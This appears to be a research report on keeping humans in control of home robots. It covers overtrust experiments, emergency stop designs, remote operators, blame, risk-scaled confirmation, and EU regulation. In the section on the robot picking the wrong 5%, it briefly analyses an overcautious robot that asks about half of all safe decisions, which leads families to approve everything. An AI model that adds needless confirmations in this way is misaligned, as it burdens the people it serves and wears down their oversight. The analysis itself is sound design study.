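The best-known experiment in a home setting is *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). Forty people aged 19 to 60 each visited a house run by the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. The robot worked properly for one group but was visibly faulty for the other, where it acted on the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

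The robot then asked its guest to do four odd things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied. Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they did what it asked about as often as participants whose robot worked properly.

The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the instructions. This is probably the share of requests that people carried out, since it matches 143 of 160 requests (four for each of 40 people), while 89.4% of 40 people would be 35.8. Compliance also varied between requests, and only 27 of the 40 people poured the juice. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness depended significantly on the task, for example on whether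 its effects could be undone.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), sorted people's explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 described simply following instructions, six expressed regret, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. The count of eight may well be too low, because the researchers didn't ask about this directly. Someone who throws away letters in a university's test house could reasonably assume that the letters are props.

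The participants were also guests, so they didn't know whether the friend wanted those letters thrown out. A robot's owner would know that about their own letters, so the experiment is better evidence about visitors, carers and babysitters than about people supervising their own robot.

#### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues tested people under more pressure in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and had a robot lead them to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some cases the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. In others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

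Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, although participants had come in through a door marked with exit signs. In this scenario everyone followed the robot, even if it had performed badly earlier. Participants began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

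Going to the back exit may have been reasonable, since the robot might have known where the fire was. The blocked room is better evidence of overtrust, but the institute gives no numbers for it.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility to a robot. If so, people would be worst at supervising a home robot in an emergency, when supervision matters most. This is hard to test because a convincing emergency is difficult to stage and a truly dangerous one would be unethical. Some of the evacuation researchers have since turned to virtual reality (*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2022).

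#### Newer studies

There doesn't seem to be a good replication of either experiment with a current home robot. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* (Kannan, Yu and colleagues) describes a smaller version of the Hertfordshire study, run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students found no significant difference in trust between a correct, a partly faulty and a faulty robot. But the average ratings they quote are all multiples of a third, which suggests about three people per group, so this is very weak evidence. A more useful observation is that people hesitated before throwing away a full bottle of dish soap and often looked to the researchers for confirmation, which they couldn't do at home.

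In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) question whether obeying a robot shows trust. They showed 46 people videos of two robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply, and why. In a fire, 79% said they would follow a small box on wheels, and 93% a larger robot with a humanlike upper body. Only 38% would hand their identity card to the small robot, and 25% to the larger one, which hardly suggests blind obedience. Some people said they would comply because a robot looked professional or cute. A real encounter reported by Robohub fits this doubt about trust. A student, Serena Booth, had a robot ask to enter a university residence, and people who felt threatened by it were just as likely to let it in as those who didn't.

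*Who Should I Believe?* by Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) is the study closest to everyday life at home. In it, 176 people watched a video of a family health robot that says it is time for the user's medication at 4 pm, although the user remembers 5 pm. When asked to imagine themselves as the user, 113 said they would take it at 4 pm and 53 said 5 pm.

In one version, the robot gave details from its records when the user questioned it. Participants who saw this version were much more likely to suspect that someone else had changed the schedule (35%, compared with 5% of those who got no explanation), but the explanation made no significant difference to what they said they would do. Of the 35 people who blamed the robot for the mismatch, 16 said they would still follow it, as did 12 of the 35 who thought another person had altered the information.

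Wang and colleagues interpret this as overtrust. But following the robot was sensible for the 63 people who thought the user had misremembered, and participants could rely only on a character's memory, not their own. Overtrust better explains the 16 who blamed the robot and obeyed it anyway. At home, a careful person could check the label on the packet, but the study didn't list that as an answer.

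Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that people often go along with a robot they have reason to doubt, but weak evidence about how often. None of them measured whether people would stop a robot that was doing something dangerous on its own. The encounters were also short. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked properly for two years and then made one serious mistake. After that long, its owner would probably have stopped watching it.

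### Ways to stop a robot

Once someone has decided to intervene, success depends on the equipment.

| Type of stop | What it depends on | How it can fail at home |
|---|---|---|
| Voice command | Microphones, speech recognition and control software that still responds | The television is loud, the speaker has had a stroke, or the software has frozen |
| Phone app | A charged phone within reach, an authorised account, a wireless link and sometimes the maker's servers | The phone is upstairs, the internet is down, or only the son has the account |
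| Physical button on the robot | Someone close enough to press it, and a circuit that works without the main software | The person has fallen, or would have to reach past moving arms |
| Remote stop | A handheld transmitter or a distant operator, plus a working link | The battery is flat, someone has mislaid the transmitter, or the connection drops |

A column in Mint (2026) argues that a personal robot needs a physical off switch that doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. This is a good requirement because the software that processes a stop command may itself have failed. But someone whose arm is in the robot's grip may struggle to reach a button on its back, so a household would probably want a wireless stop as well.

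A wireless stop control is safer if it sends the robot a regular signal, perhaps several times a second, and the robot stops when the signal doesn't arrive. A flat battery in the control then halts the robot instead of leaving it uncontrolled. But patchy Wi-Fi would also halt it, possibly while it is on the stairs.

People can't use even a working remote if the robot knocks it out of their hands. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to copy human movements and apparently malfunctioned. It is unclear whether the remote could have stopped the robot.

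A robot can make some stops automatically. Stiber and colleagues' coffee robot used a camera to detect hands in its working area. When it detected one, the arm paused and a speaker told the person to move their hand. This removes the delay while a person notices a problem and decides to stop the robot, but the software detects only hands, so it would miss an elbow or a toddler's head.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

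Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine:

1. Cut the power at once.
2. Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power.
3. Bring it to a controlled halt and leave the power on.

Cutting the power immediately works for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright and could fall onto the person who pressed the stop button. Brakes that lock its joints would keep it from crumpling, but it would still topple over if it was in mid-step.

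A robot lifting a man out of bed might drop him if its arms lost power. If its brakes locked when the power failed, it would hold him, possibly in a painful position, until somebody released him. A robot holding a pan of hot oil would spill the oil if its gripper opened, but might leave the pan over a lit hob if the gripper stayed shut. To reach a safe state, it would have to set the pan down somewhere stable, turn off the heat and move its arm away.

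The stop button on such robots should therefore usually start a short routine. The humanoid might spread its feet, crouch and sit down before the power goes off. The robot keeps moving for the few seconds this takes, and the routine relies on software that may be faulty. A sensible fallback would be to cut the power if the robot hasn't settled within a set time. Designers would then have to weigh the risk of a fall against the risk of letting a malfunctioning robot keep moving.

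#### The robot on the floor in Beijing

The right way to stop a robot can change within a second. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote connection reportedly failed. Engineers tried to restrain it and appeared to struggle to power it down. Cutting the power while the robot was upright would have made it fall, but once it was on its back, doing so would have been much safer than letting it thrash.

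The widely repeated claim that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off is less certain. The Mint column makes the claim outright, and *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), from the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, says technicians had to hold the robot down by force instead of using a remote shutdown or an emergency stop. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says only that operators struggled to shut it down and attributes the behaviour to a technical fault. The reports seem to draw largely on video, and none of them establishes whether the robot had a stop button or, if it did, why nobody used it.

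Even the cautious version is worrying for homes. Several engineers were standing nearby and expected to deal with the robot. An 80-year-old living alone couldn't have held it down, and it would have been unsafe to try.

### Remote operators as supervisors

A company's operator could in principle take over when the owner is asleep or out. But NEO's operators need the owner's permission to connect. This rule protects her privacy, but it also prevents them from spotting a danger before she lets them in. Constant monitoring by an operator might catch more accidents, though it would mean a stranger watching the household all day. Blurring people in the picture makes this less intrusive, but it may hide whether someone on the sofa is asleep or unconscious.

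Delay makes the operator's job harder because the picture is slightly old when it arrives and the command takes time to travel back. For illustration, if each direction takes 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels an extra 20 centimetres before it responds. That is small compared with the metre it travels while a person reacts, but it is enough to hit a child's hand on the edge of a table. A bad home connection could make the delay much longer.

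The operator may also see too little. Head cameras don't show a toddler standing behind the robot's legs. Poor depth perception also made it hard for Kannan and colleagues' hidden operator to steer precisely, even though the operator stood only about 9 metres from the robot. A headset should help with depth, but it can't show areas outside the cameras' view.

A company will also be tempted to give each operator several robots. Suppose one person looks after ten robots, and each needs three minutes of help an hour. The operator is busy for half of every hour, so a robot that needs help at a random moment has roughly an even chance of having to wait. Waits become more likely if a faulty update makes all ten robots malfunction at once.

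Jiang and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to be able to step in, and that robots need to ask for help. These requests would help an operator decide which robots to attend to, but only among robots that have detected their own problems. The robot taking tablets to the wrong person wouldn't ask for help because it wouldn't have detected its mistake.

### Who gets the blame

Suppose a robot tidying at night pushes a blanket against a heater and starts a fire while its owner is asleep. The manual requires her to supervise the robot at all times, and her phone has a stop button. She is formally overseeing the robot, but she has no chance of preventing the fire.

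The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human, despite having little control over what happened, similarly absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and its maker. The robot's owner fits this description well. She would also fail the tracing condition, since nobody gave her a realistic understanding of what she was answerable for.

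Ben Green makes a related objection to laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. He reviewed 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by reassuring the public about a flawed system and shifting responsibility onto the workers who use it. Green wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it. His evidence concerns officials who are at work and paid to be attentive, so the objection seems even stronger for someone asleep in her bedroom.

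The best reply is that even an imperfect supervisor will catch some mistakes, so oversight can still reduce harm if it suits what people can do. Many household mistakes take time to cause harm. If the robot leaves boxes by the door until the next morning, or a daughter checks the pill organiser on Sundays before anyone uses it, the supervisor has hours instead of two seconds to notice a mistake. People also refuse some requests; 13 guests, for example, didn't pour juice into the plant when the robot asked.

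Whether supervision makes a household safer overall depends on how the robot's maker responds. Suppose a robot would make ten dangerous mistakes a year and its owner catches three, leaving seven. If the maker counts on her supervision and sells a less careful robot that makes fourteen, she catches about four at the same rate, leaving about ten. The household is no safer than it would be with the more careful robot and no supervision, and the owner now appears to be at fault for the ten mistakes she missed.

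Elish's and Green's objections therefore seem right about fast accidents and about people who can't watch the robot, but much weaker for slow mistakes that someone has the time and means to correct. A maker that wants to rely on its customers as supervisors could first ask ordinary owners to stop the robot while they are cooking or half asleep, and publish how many manage it in time. If most of them can't, an instruction in the manual to supervise the robot shouldn't make owners responsible for an accident.

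## How can people keep control and still benefit from the robot's autonomy?

People can keep a good deal of control over a robot that works alone if they choose its goals and limits in advance and approve only the few decisions that could do serious or lasting harm. The hard part is identifying those decisions. A robot that gets this wrong will either interrupt its owner unnecessarily or do something she would have stopped.

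### Is there really a trade-off?

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, measure separately how much a person is involved while the robot runs and how far the robot itself works towards a goal. They think a simple scale from manual control to full autonomy is too narrow. On that scale, every decision the robot makes is one the person doesn't make. They reviewed 500 research papers, 235 of which defined robot autonomy or implied a definition, and about three quarters of those 235 treated it as the absence of a human operator.

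| | Robot works towards a goal | Robot has no goal of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Person heavily involved | Drone swarm with an operator | Teleoperated robot |
| Person hardly involved | Robot vacuum cleaner | Robot that wanders at random |

More autonomy for a robot doesn't always mean less control for people, or the drone swarm would be impossible. This argument is conceptual, though, and the swarm is a poor model for a home because its operator is busy the whole time, while people buy home robots so that they don't have to be.

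The taxonomy also separately covers what people specify before the robot starts. Specifying things in advance seems more promising for homes. The mother who put her keepsakes on a high shelf before going out to lunch kept control this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether people also feel in control in such cases.

### Who programs the robot

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people about four versions of Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Participants watched a 90-second video and read a description of each version. They then answered six questions about their sense of agency, meaning how far they would feel in control of their actions and the consequences. From the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers estimated this model:

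sense of agency = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone steers it. T is 1 if a third party, such as the maker or a remote operator, programs or steers the robot, and 0 if the user does.

| Robot | A | T | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The maker programs it, then it acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
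| A company's operator steers it | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered users' sense of agency more than letting the robot act alone. Third-party involvement lowered it by about 2 points when someone steered the robot, but only by about 1 point (−1.996 + 0.980) when the robot acted alone. In the model, trusting the operator, as reported by users, added 1.25 points, so their sense of agency with the operator's robot was roughly the same as with the one they would teach themselves.

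Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot programmed by its user can preserve much of the user's sense of agency. That is true compared with the maker's robot, but the score of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale. The description of the teachable robot also said that the user could take over with a controller whenever she was dissatisfied, so some of the benefit may come from the controller rather than the teaching.

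The sample is a further reason for caution. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and the researchers recruited them at an American university. None of them used a robot. A 75-year-old who has lived with one for a year might answer differently.

Participants also ranked the four robots for six household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, they liked the two autonomous robots best. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with their ill mother, they most often preferred to control the robot themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching their own medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they controlled themselves first and the maker's autonomous robot last.

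People who want control over a risky task may not be good at it, and some participants doubted that they could steer the robot well. Someone recovering from surgery may be drowsy, for example, so it might be safer for the robot to steer itself while she checks the label on the packet.

### Choosing an appointment and steering the biscuits

An experiment with a real robot supports dividing the work this way. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality* (2019), Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues invited 50 people aged 19 to 80 to a house where a robot called Sunflower helped them with four tasks. Each person did every task twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves.

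| Task | What the person decided in the semi-autonomous version | Preferred semi-autonomous | Preferred fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a doctor's appointment | The time slot and the reminder | 84% | 12% |
| Building a Lego figure | When to see the next instruction | 78% | 20% |
| Dancing | Which steps the robot copied | 48% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits to the living room | Each turn and stop, by voice | 18% | 78% |

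(One passage of the paper reverses the two figures for the biscuit task, but its abstract and discussion support the version here.) People felt more in control in the semi-autonomous version of every task, including the biscuit task, but they didn't want that control when it meant giving the robot directions such as "go left". Some felt "infantilised" when the robot chose the doctor's appointment.

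The person's input is more useful for the appointment than for the biscuits. Only she knows that she has half promised to see a friend on Thursday, so her choice improves the result, whereas the robot can find the living room without her. Asking was also valuable in the off-switch game because the person knew something the robot didn't.

Participants rated both tasks as fairly critical, with a median of 4 out of 5, because guests can't eat biscuits that have fallen on the floor. But across the study, Chanseau and colleagues found no significant link between how critical people considered a task and which version they preferred. This seems to conflict with the study of the four Stretch robots, where people wanted more control over riskier tasks. However, an ethics committee ruled out anything dangerous, including replacing the biscuits with glasses, so the Sunflower study can't show what people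 want when a mistake could cause serious harm, such as triggering a child's allergy.

The manual version of the biscuit task also worked rather badly. A hidden experimenter relayed the voice commands with a delay, and the robot sometimes took its own route. Some people may have preferred the autonomous version partly for these reasons.

### Teaching the robot by demonstration

A person can teach a robot a task by guiding its arm or steering it with a controller while it records camera pictures and the matching movements. Software then uses these recordings to train a model to produce similar movements when it receives similar pictures. This suits preferences that are easy to show but tedious to describe, such as how someone likes her towels folded.

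A demonstration shows what a person did but not why. If a woman always puts the blue mug on the top shelf so her grandson can't reach it, the robot might learn that blue things belong on top shelves. It might then put a glass mug he shouldn't touch on the bottom shelf, where he can reach it.

A robot may also be able to do a task without being able to tell when it should. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines models that turn pictures and an instruction directly into movements. In a simulated kitchen, these models could carry out a task even when the instruction was empty or nonsense. A simple check can keep the robot still when there is no instruction, but it wouldn't help if the robot mistook a remark on the television for an order. All the results come from one simulated kitchen layout, so they show a possible fault but not how common it would be in homes.

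If a son teaches his mother's robot in a shared home, then from her point of view a third party has programmed it. She may therefore not gain the sense of agency she would have had from teaching it herself, although nobody has tested this.

### Standing rules and no-go areas

Standing rules let people decide something once instead of every day. A no-go area is usually a shape on the robot's map that the path planner treats like a wall. A rule such as "no vacuuming after eight" needs only a clock. The maker can enforce both with ordinary code outside the AI model. This is an advantage because the models in the RobotValues tests often failed to follow a stated priority.

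Rules about objects are less reliable. "Never touch medicines" works only if the robot recognises medicine, so it won't stop a robot that mistakes tablets for sweets. A locked cabinet protects the tablets better.

Even a rule that the robot follows perfectly can have bad effects. A robot that isn't allowed in the bathroom can't check on someone who has fallen there. The household could add an exception for emergencies, but the robot would then have to judge what counts as an emergency, which is the kind of judgement the rule was meant to avoid. Rules also go out of date, so it would help if the robot listed them every few months and asked whether they still apply.

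### Confirmation scaled to risk

A robot can limit its questions to cases where a mistake would be worse than an interruption. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a software gate that makes this comparison for instructions. The gate estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then uses a table of losses to pick the response with the lowest expected loss.

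| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone tells the robot to heat some oil, and the gate estimates a 90% chance that the order is clear and safe and a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The expected loss is 2 (0.1 × 20) for carrying out the order, 1.1 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) for asking and 3.6 (0.9 × 4) for refusing, so the robot asks. At 97% and 3%, the expected loss is 0.6 for carrying out the order and 1.03 for asking, so the robot goes ahead. If the only doubt is about safety, the robot must be more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure that the order is safe to go ahead without asking.

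The penalties in the table express preferences, not measurements, so in a home somebody has to choose them. A parent who works from home may set a much higher penalty for interruptions than a lonely widower would. Changing a number in the table is at least easier than retraining a model.

The probabilities are harder to get right. Derner's gate queries a language model about the instruction ten times and counts the answers. It combines these counts with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk, using a formula fitted to earlier household examples. In tests with three small models, the average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods such as prompting the model directly. The gate let through none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

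Zero failures out of 142 is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be about 2%. The tests used written instructions and scene descriptions, so they didn't show whether the gate would work if the robot had to detect a child in a doorway. With two of the six model set-ups, a cruder version that relied only on the vote never carried out a clear instruction. This can happen when even a unanimous vote is right too rarely to meet the 95% threshold.

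Phone software offers a rougher approach that is easier to understand. In *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, a model blocks any step that would directly cause serious or irreversible consequences, such as a final payment or a permanent deletion. It also blocks important steps when essential information is missing, but usually allows scrolling and opening pages. A home robot could similarly open a cupboard without asking, but ask before emptying it. The distinction is harder to draw at home, though, because a phone labels its "delete" button, while dropping a will into a rubbish bin looks the same as dropping in an envelope.

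### Changing the level of robot autonomy

Variable autonomy means the robot's independence changes with the situation. For example, the robot could carry a tray down the hallway alone and let the user guide its arm at the bedside. Variable autonomy can also help people build trust gradually. A few of Chanseau's participants liked the idea of guiding the Sunflower robot until they knew how reliable it was.

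The performance evidence comes from remotely operated robots outside the home. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) summarises experiments in a maze-like arena in which operators could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive. Switching worked better in various circumstances than either steering or autonomy alone, presumably because operators could take over when the robot struggled and hand back control when they were busy.

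If the robot can also change its level of autonomy, it and the person may compete for control. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, reduced such conflicts and collisions with a system that ranks reasons for switching by how critical they are and considers the operator's state and intentions. However, their operators had only one job, and no other person was trying to control the robot.

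A person and a robot may each act as if the other is in control. For example, a woman might let go of the controller because she believes the robot will hold the soup level, while the robot is still waiting for her next command. The robot should therefore announce who has control and keep the soup level until someone has clearly taken over. A household can also gradually give the robot more autonomy than anyone intended, because more autonomy saves effort every day and nobody has a reason to reduce it until something goes wrong.

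### Previews and undo

A preview shows what the robot plans to do. For example, a robot that has sorted a cupboard could send its owner pictures of twenty things it plans to throw out. If she checks each picture in two seconds, she needs 40 seconds, whereas answering twenty separate questions at 20 seconds each would take almost seven minutes. The benefit disappears if she stops looking at the pictures, and a preview can't show that the robot will drop something on the way.

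Undo works best if designers build a delay into the action. If the robot keeps the twenty things in a crate for a week before throwing them out, the person can still change their mind. The crate takes up space, and somebody has to look inside, but it can save letters that a hurried person approved for disposal by mistake.

Many actions can't have a delay like that. People can't undo a hot water spill or take back a photograph that has reached a stranger. *Initiation Safety* (2026) argues that harm often starts at the first act that is hard to undo. It proposes that a robot begin with small, reversible probes and go further only if the response is good. Its example is a robot deciding whether to greet someone, but the idea should also apply to chores. A robot could hold out a cup and let go only after it feels a firm grip. This relies on the robot reading the person's response correctly, and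 it could mistake a brief touch for a grip.

### When asking and answering are hard work

All these methods take some effort from the user, and pressing a button can be much harder for someone who can't move her hands. People with motor impairments also have more to gain from a robot. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) notes that many of them want more privacy and time alone, which a robot may be able to give them if they stay in control of it.

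Someone with limited movement can still direct a robot. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes how Henry, a man with motor impairments, used a feeding robot in his own home in California. He controlled it through a web page, using a head tracker and a mouse with one button, and it performed more than 130 feeding movements with yogurt and a silicone spoon. Eight other people who had difficulty feeding themselves tried the system in a laboratory. The home trial shows that the system can work outside a laboratory, but because it had only one user, it doesn't show how many others could use the system or would want to.

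A robot can also save people effort by asking for their general preferences. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis described in plain language how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. One sentence could replace many small corrections if the software interprets a phrase like "not too close" as the speaker meant it.

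These users don't always need more robot autonomy. Yang's team reports that *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that greater robot autonomy improved performance in a grasping task but lowered the user's sense of agency. *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that fully autonomous robots may discourage people with motor impairments from using the abilities they still have. Someone who can lift a cup slowly may prefer a robot that steadies her arm to one that lifts the cup for her.

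#### Control through natural signals

Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, examine a method that needs no commands at all. In what they call implicit control, the robot acts alone but adjusts to things the person does naturally. They analysed comments from users of two feeding robots:

- WAFFLE uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing, talking and head movements. The robot pauses while the person is busy and brings the spoon when she seems ready.
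- CRAFTT uses a camera to track facial expressions, head movements and gaze. If the person seems uncomfortable compared with her usual state, the robot changes how fast the spoon approaches and how close it stops.

Seventeen people tried WAFFLE and compared it with a robot that came when they opened their mouths and one that came at fixed intervals. Many felt in control with WAFFLE even though they gave it no commands. The researchers considered 15 comments about WAFFLE relevant to how responsive and intuitive it was, and 11 of them described this feeling, as did 13 of 15 for CRAFTT. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said it let them talk and eat at the same time. Some CRAFTT users liked a faster robot, while others liked a slower one.

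WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so people had to go back to watching the robot. Some felt they had to sit "unnaturally still" to avoid triggering it. A few preferred opening their mouths because that was a clear signal, and one pointed out that they had to think of something to do to delay WAFFLE. Even if the sensor works perfectly, the robot can misinterpret a wince, because the person may be reacting to bad news rather than to the spoon.

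The evidence on disabled users is limited, because only two of the 43 participants across both studies had motor impairments. Some of the researchers had helped build the robots, and one person sorted the comments from each study.

A more basic problem is that the studies measured whether people felt in control, which doesn't show that they were. A robot could respond smoothly to chewing and still serve the wrong food, or send recordings of the user's face to its maker. Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control for repetitive coordination and for tasks where comfort matters, if the signals are easy to interpret. They also suggest it can work alongside explicit controls such as a safety override. That seems right, because people need a more reliable way to stop a robot in an emergency than raising an eyebrow.

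### Dividing up one household's decisions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a couple live with their four-year-old son and the woman's mother, Irene, who takes heart tablets and keeps old letters. Their robot makes 200 decisions a day that somebody could in principle approve. That excludes decisions such as braking for the boy, when there is no time to ask. The household could sort these 200 decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.

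| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Where the mugs go, which room to clean first (150 a day). The robot decides. | Washing clothes, throwing out food packaging (30 a day). The robot follows rules the family set in advance. |
| **Serious harm** | Where it parks at night, turning down the heating in Irene's room (10 a day). The robot stays within fixed limits and tells the people affected. | Handing out tablets, discarding papers, carrying hot pans through the living room (10 a day). The robot asks first. |

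If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, approving all 200 decisions would take about 67 minutes a day, which could easily be more time than the robot saves. Confirming only the riskiest 5%, the ten in the bottom right corner, would take under four minutes. Someone who needs a minute to answer with a head tracker would spend ten minutes instead of more than three hours.

The questions also need to reach the right person. Irene should decide about her own letters and tablets unless there is a documented reason to doubt her capacity. The parents should decide about hot pans near their son.

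The family can make some decisions safer to leave to the robot. If the robot puts discarded papers in a crate that Irene checks on Sundays, mistakes are easy to undo and it no longer needs to ask about each paper. If a locked dispenser releases the tablets, the robot can remind her to take them without handling them. The robot should probably still ask when the person has something to contribute, as with the doctor's appointment, even if a mistake would be minor.

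### When the robot picks the wrong 5%

The figure of under four minutes assumes the robot recognises exactly the right ten decisions. If it has to sort the decisions itself, it will miss some risks and ask about some harmless things.

| Risky decisions it recognises | Safe decisions it asks about anyway | Questions a day | Time at 20 seconds each | Risky decisions nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
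| 10 of 10 | None | 10 | 3 minutes | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 5% of 190 | About 18 | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 8 of 10 | 20% of 190 | 46 | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 10 of 10 | 50% of 190 | 105 | 35 minutes | 0 |

The last row is plausible, since Claude Opus 5.5 was about that cautious with single pictures in the tests by Cui and colleagues. If the robot asked 105 questions a day and more than 90% of them were pointless, the family would probably start approving everything, and even the ten useful questions would no longer protect anyone.

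A robot that overlooks the risk in two decisions a day does so 730 times a year, though most of those decisions would turn out fine. Suppose the robot gets 1% of its risky decisions wrong, about 37 a year, and the family catches every mistake the robot asks about. If the robot is just as likely to overlook the risk in its good decisions as in its bad ones, about 7 mistakes a year get through.

That is probably too optimistic, because one error can cause the robot both to make a bad decision and to class it as minor. If the robot mistakes Irene's heart tablets for sweets, it may decide to give one to her grandson, and it will also class this as a minor decision that needs no approval. If all 37 of its mistakes were like this, the daily questions would prevent none of them.

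A household can reduce this danger by fixing some of the categories in advance. The robot could ask before it takes anything from a particular cupboard or puts anything in the outside bin, however it identifies the object. Pu and colleagues gave their safety checker a similar list of dangerous combinations, such as a sealed container in a microwave or water with hot oil. These lists are crude and incomplete, but the bin and cupboard rules are still more reliable because they depend on where the robot's arm is going, which the robot can usually track more accurately than it can identify what it is holding.

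The family could also check a few of the decisions that the robot classified as safe. If the robot misses two risks a day, five random checks a day would find only one or two of them a month. That would show the family that the robot's sorting is unreliable, but it would be much too slow to protect the boy from the tablets.

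## What do laws and safety standards require?

A family can't easily test whether a robot will mistake heart tablets for sweets, so the law makes such testing mostly the maker's job. In the EU, a maker must make sure a robot is safe before selling it, and usually has to pay if a defect hurts someone. These rules deal with injuries much better than with conflicts of interest. The duties specific to high-risk AI, including human oversight, start in December 2027 or August 2028, and may never apply to some home robots.

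A company might want to sell a humanoid home assistant across the EU that tidies, carries hot drinks, connects to Wi-Fi and gets monthly software updates. The most important laws for the robot's safety are the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact and postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

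| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 14 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that an official correction changed the date by six days. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, still gave the date as 20 January 2027.

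### When is a home humanoid high-risk?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows two ways a home robot could count as high-risk. One depends on the product, and both of these conditions must hold:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or is itself such a product.
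2. That law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale, because of risks to health or safety.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the obvious product law for humanoids, but it may not cover those built for the home. It defines machinery broadly enough to include almost anything with a motor and moving parts, but excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot that vacuums and washes up seems to be a household appliance, and its Wi-Fi brings it under the radio rules.

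This matters because the Omnibus disregards independent assessments if a product needs them only for reasons such as radio interference. A humanoid classed as a household appliance might therefore never become high-risk through the product rules. It seems more natural to treat it as machinery, since it can carry a kettle around the house and fall on people. The European Commission also listed ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots under the older machinery directive. However, the text of the regulation doesn't settle which category applies.

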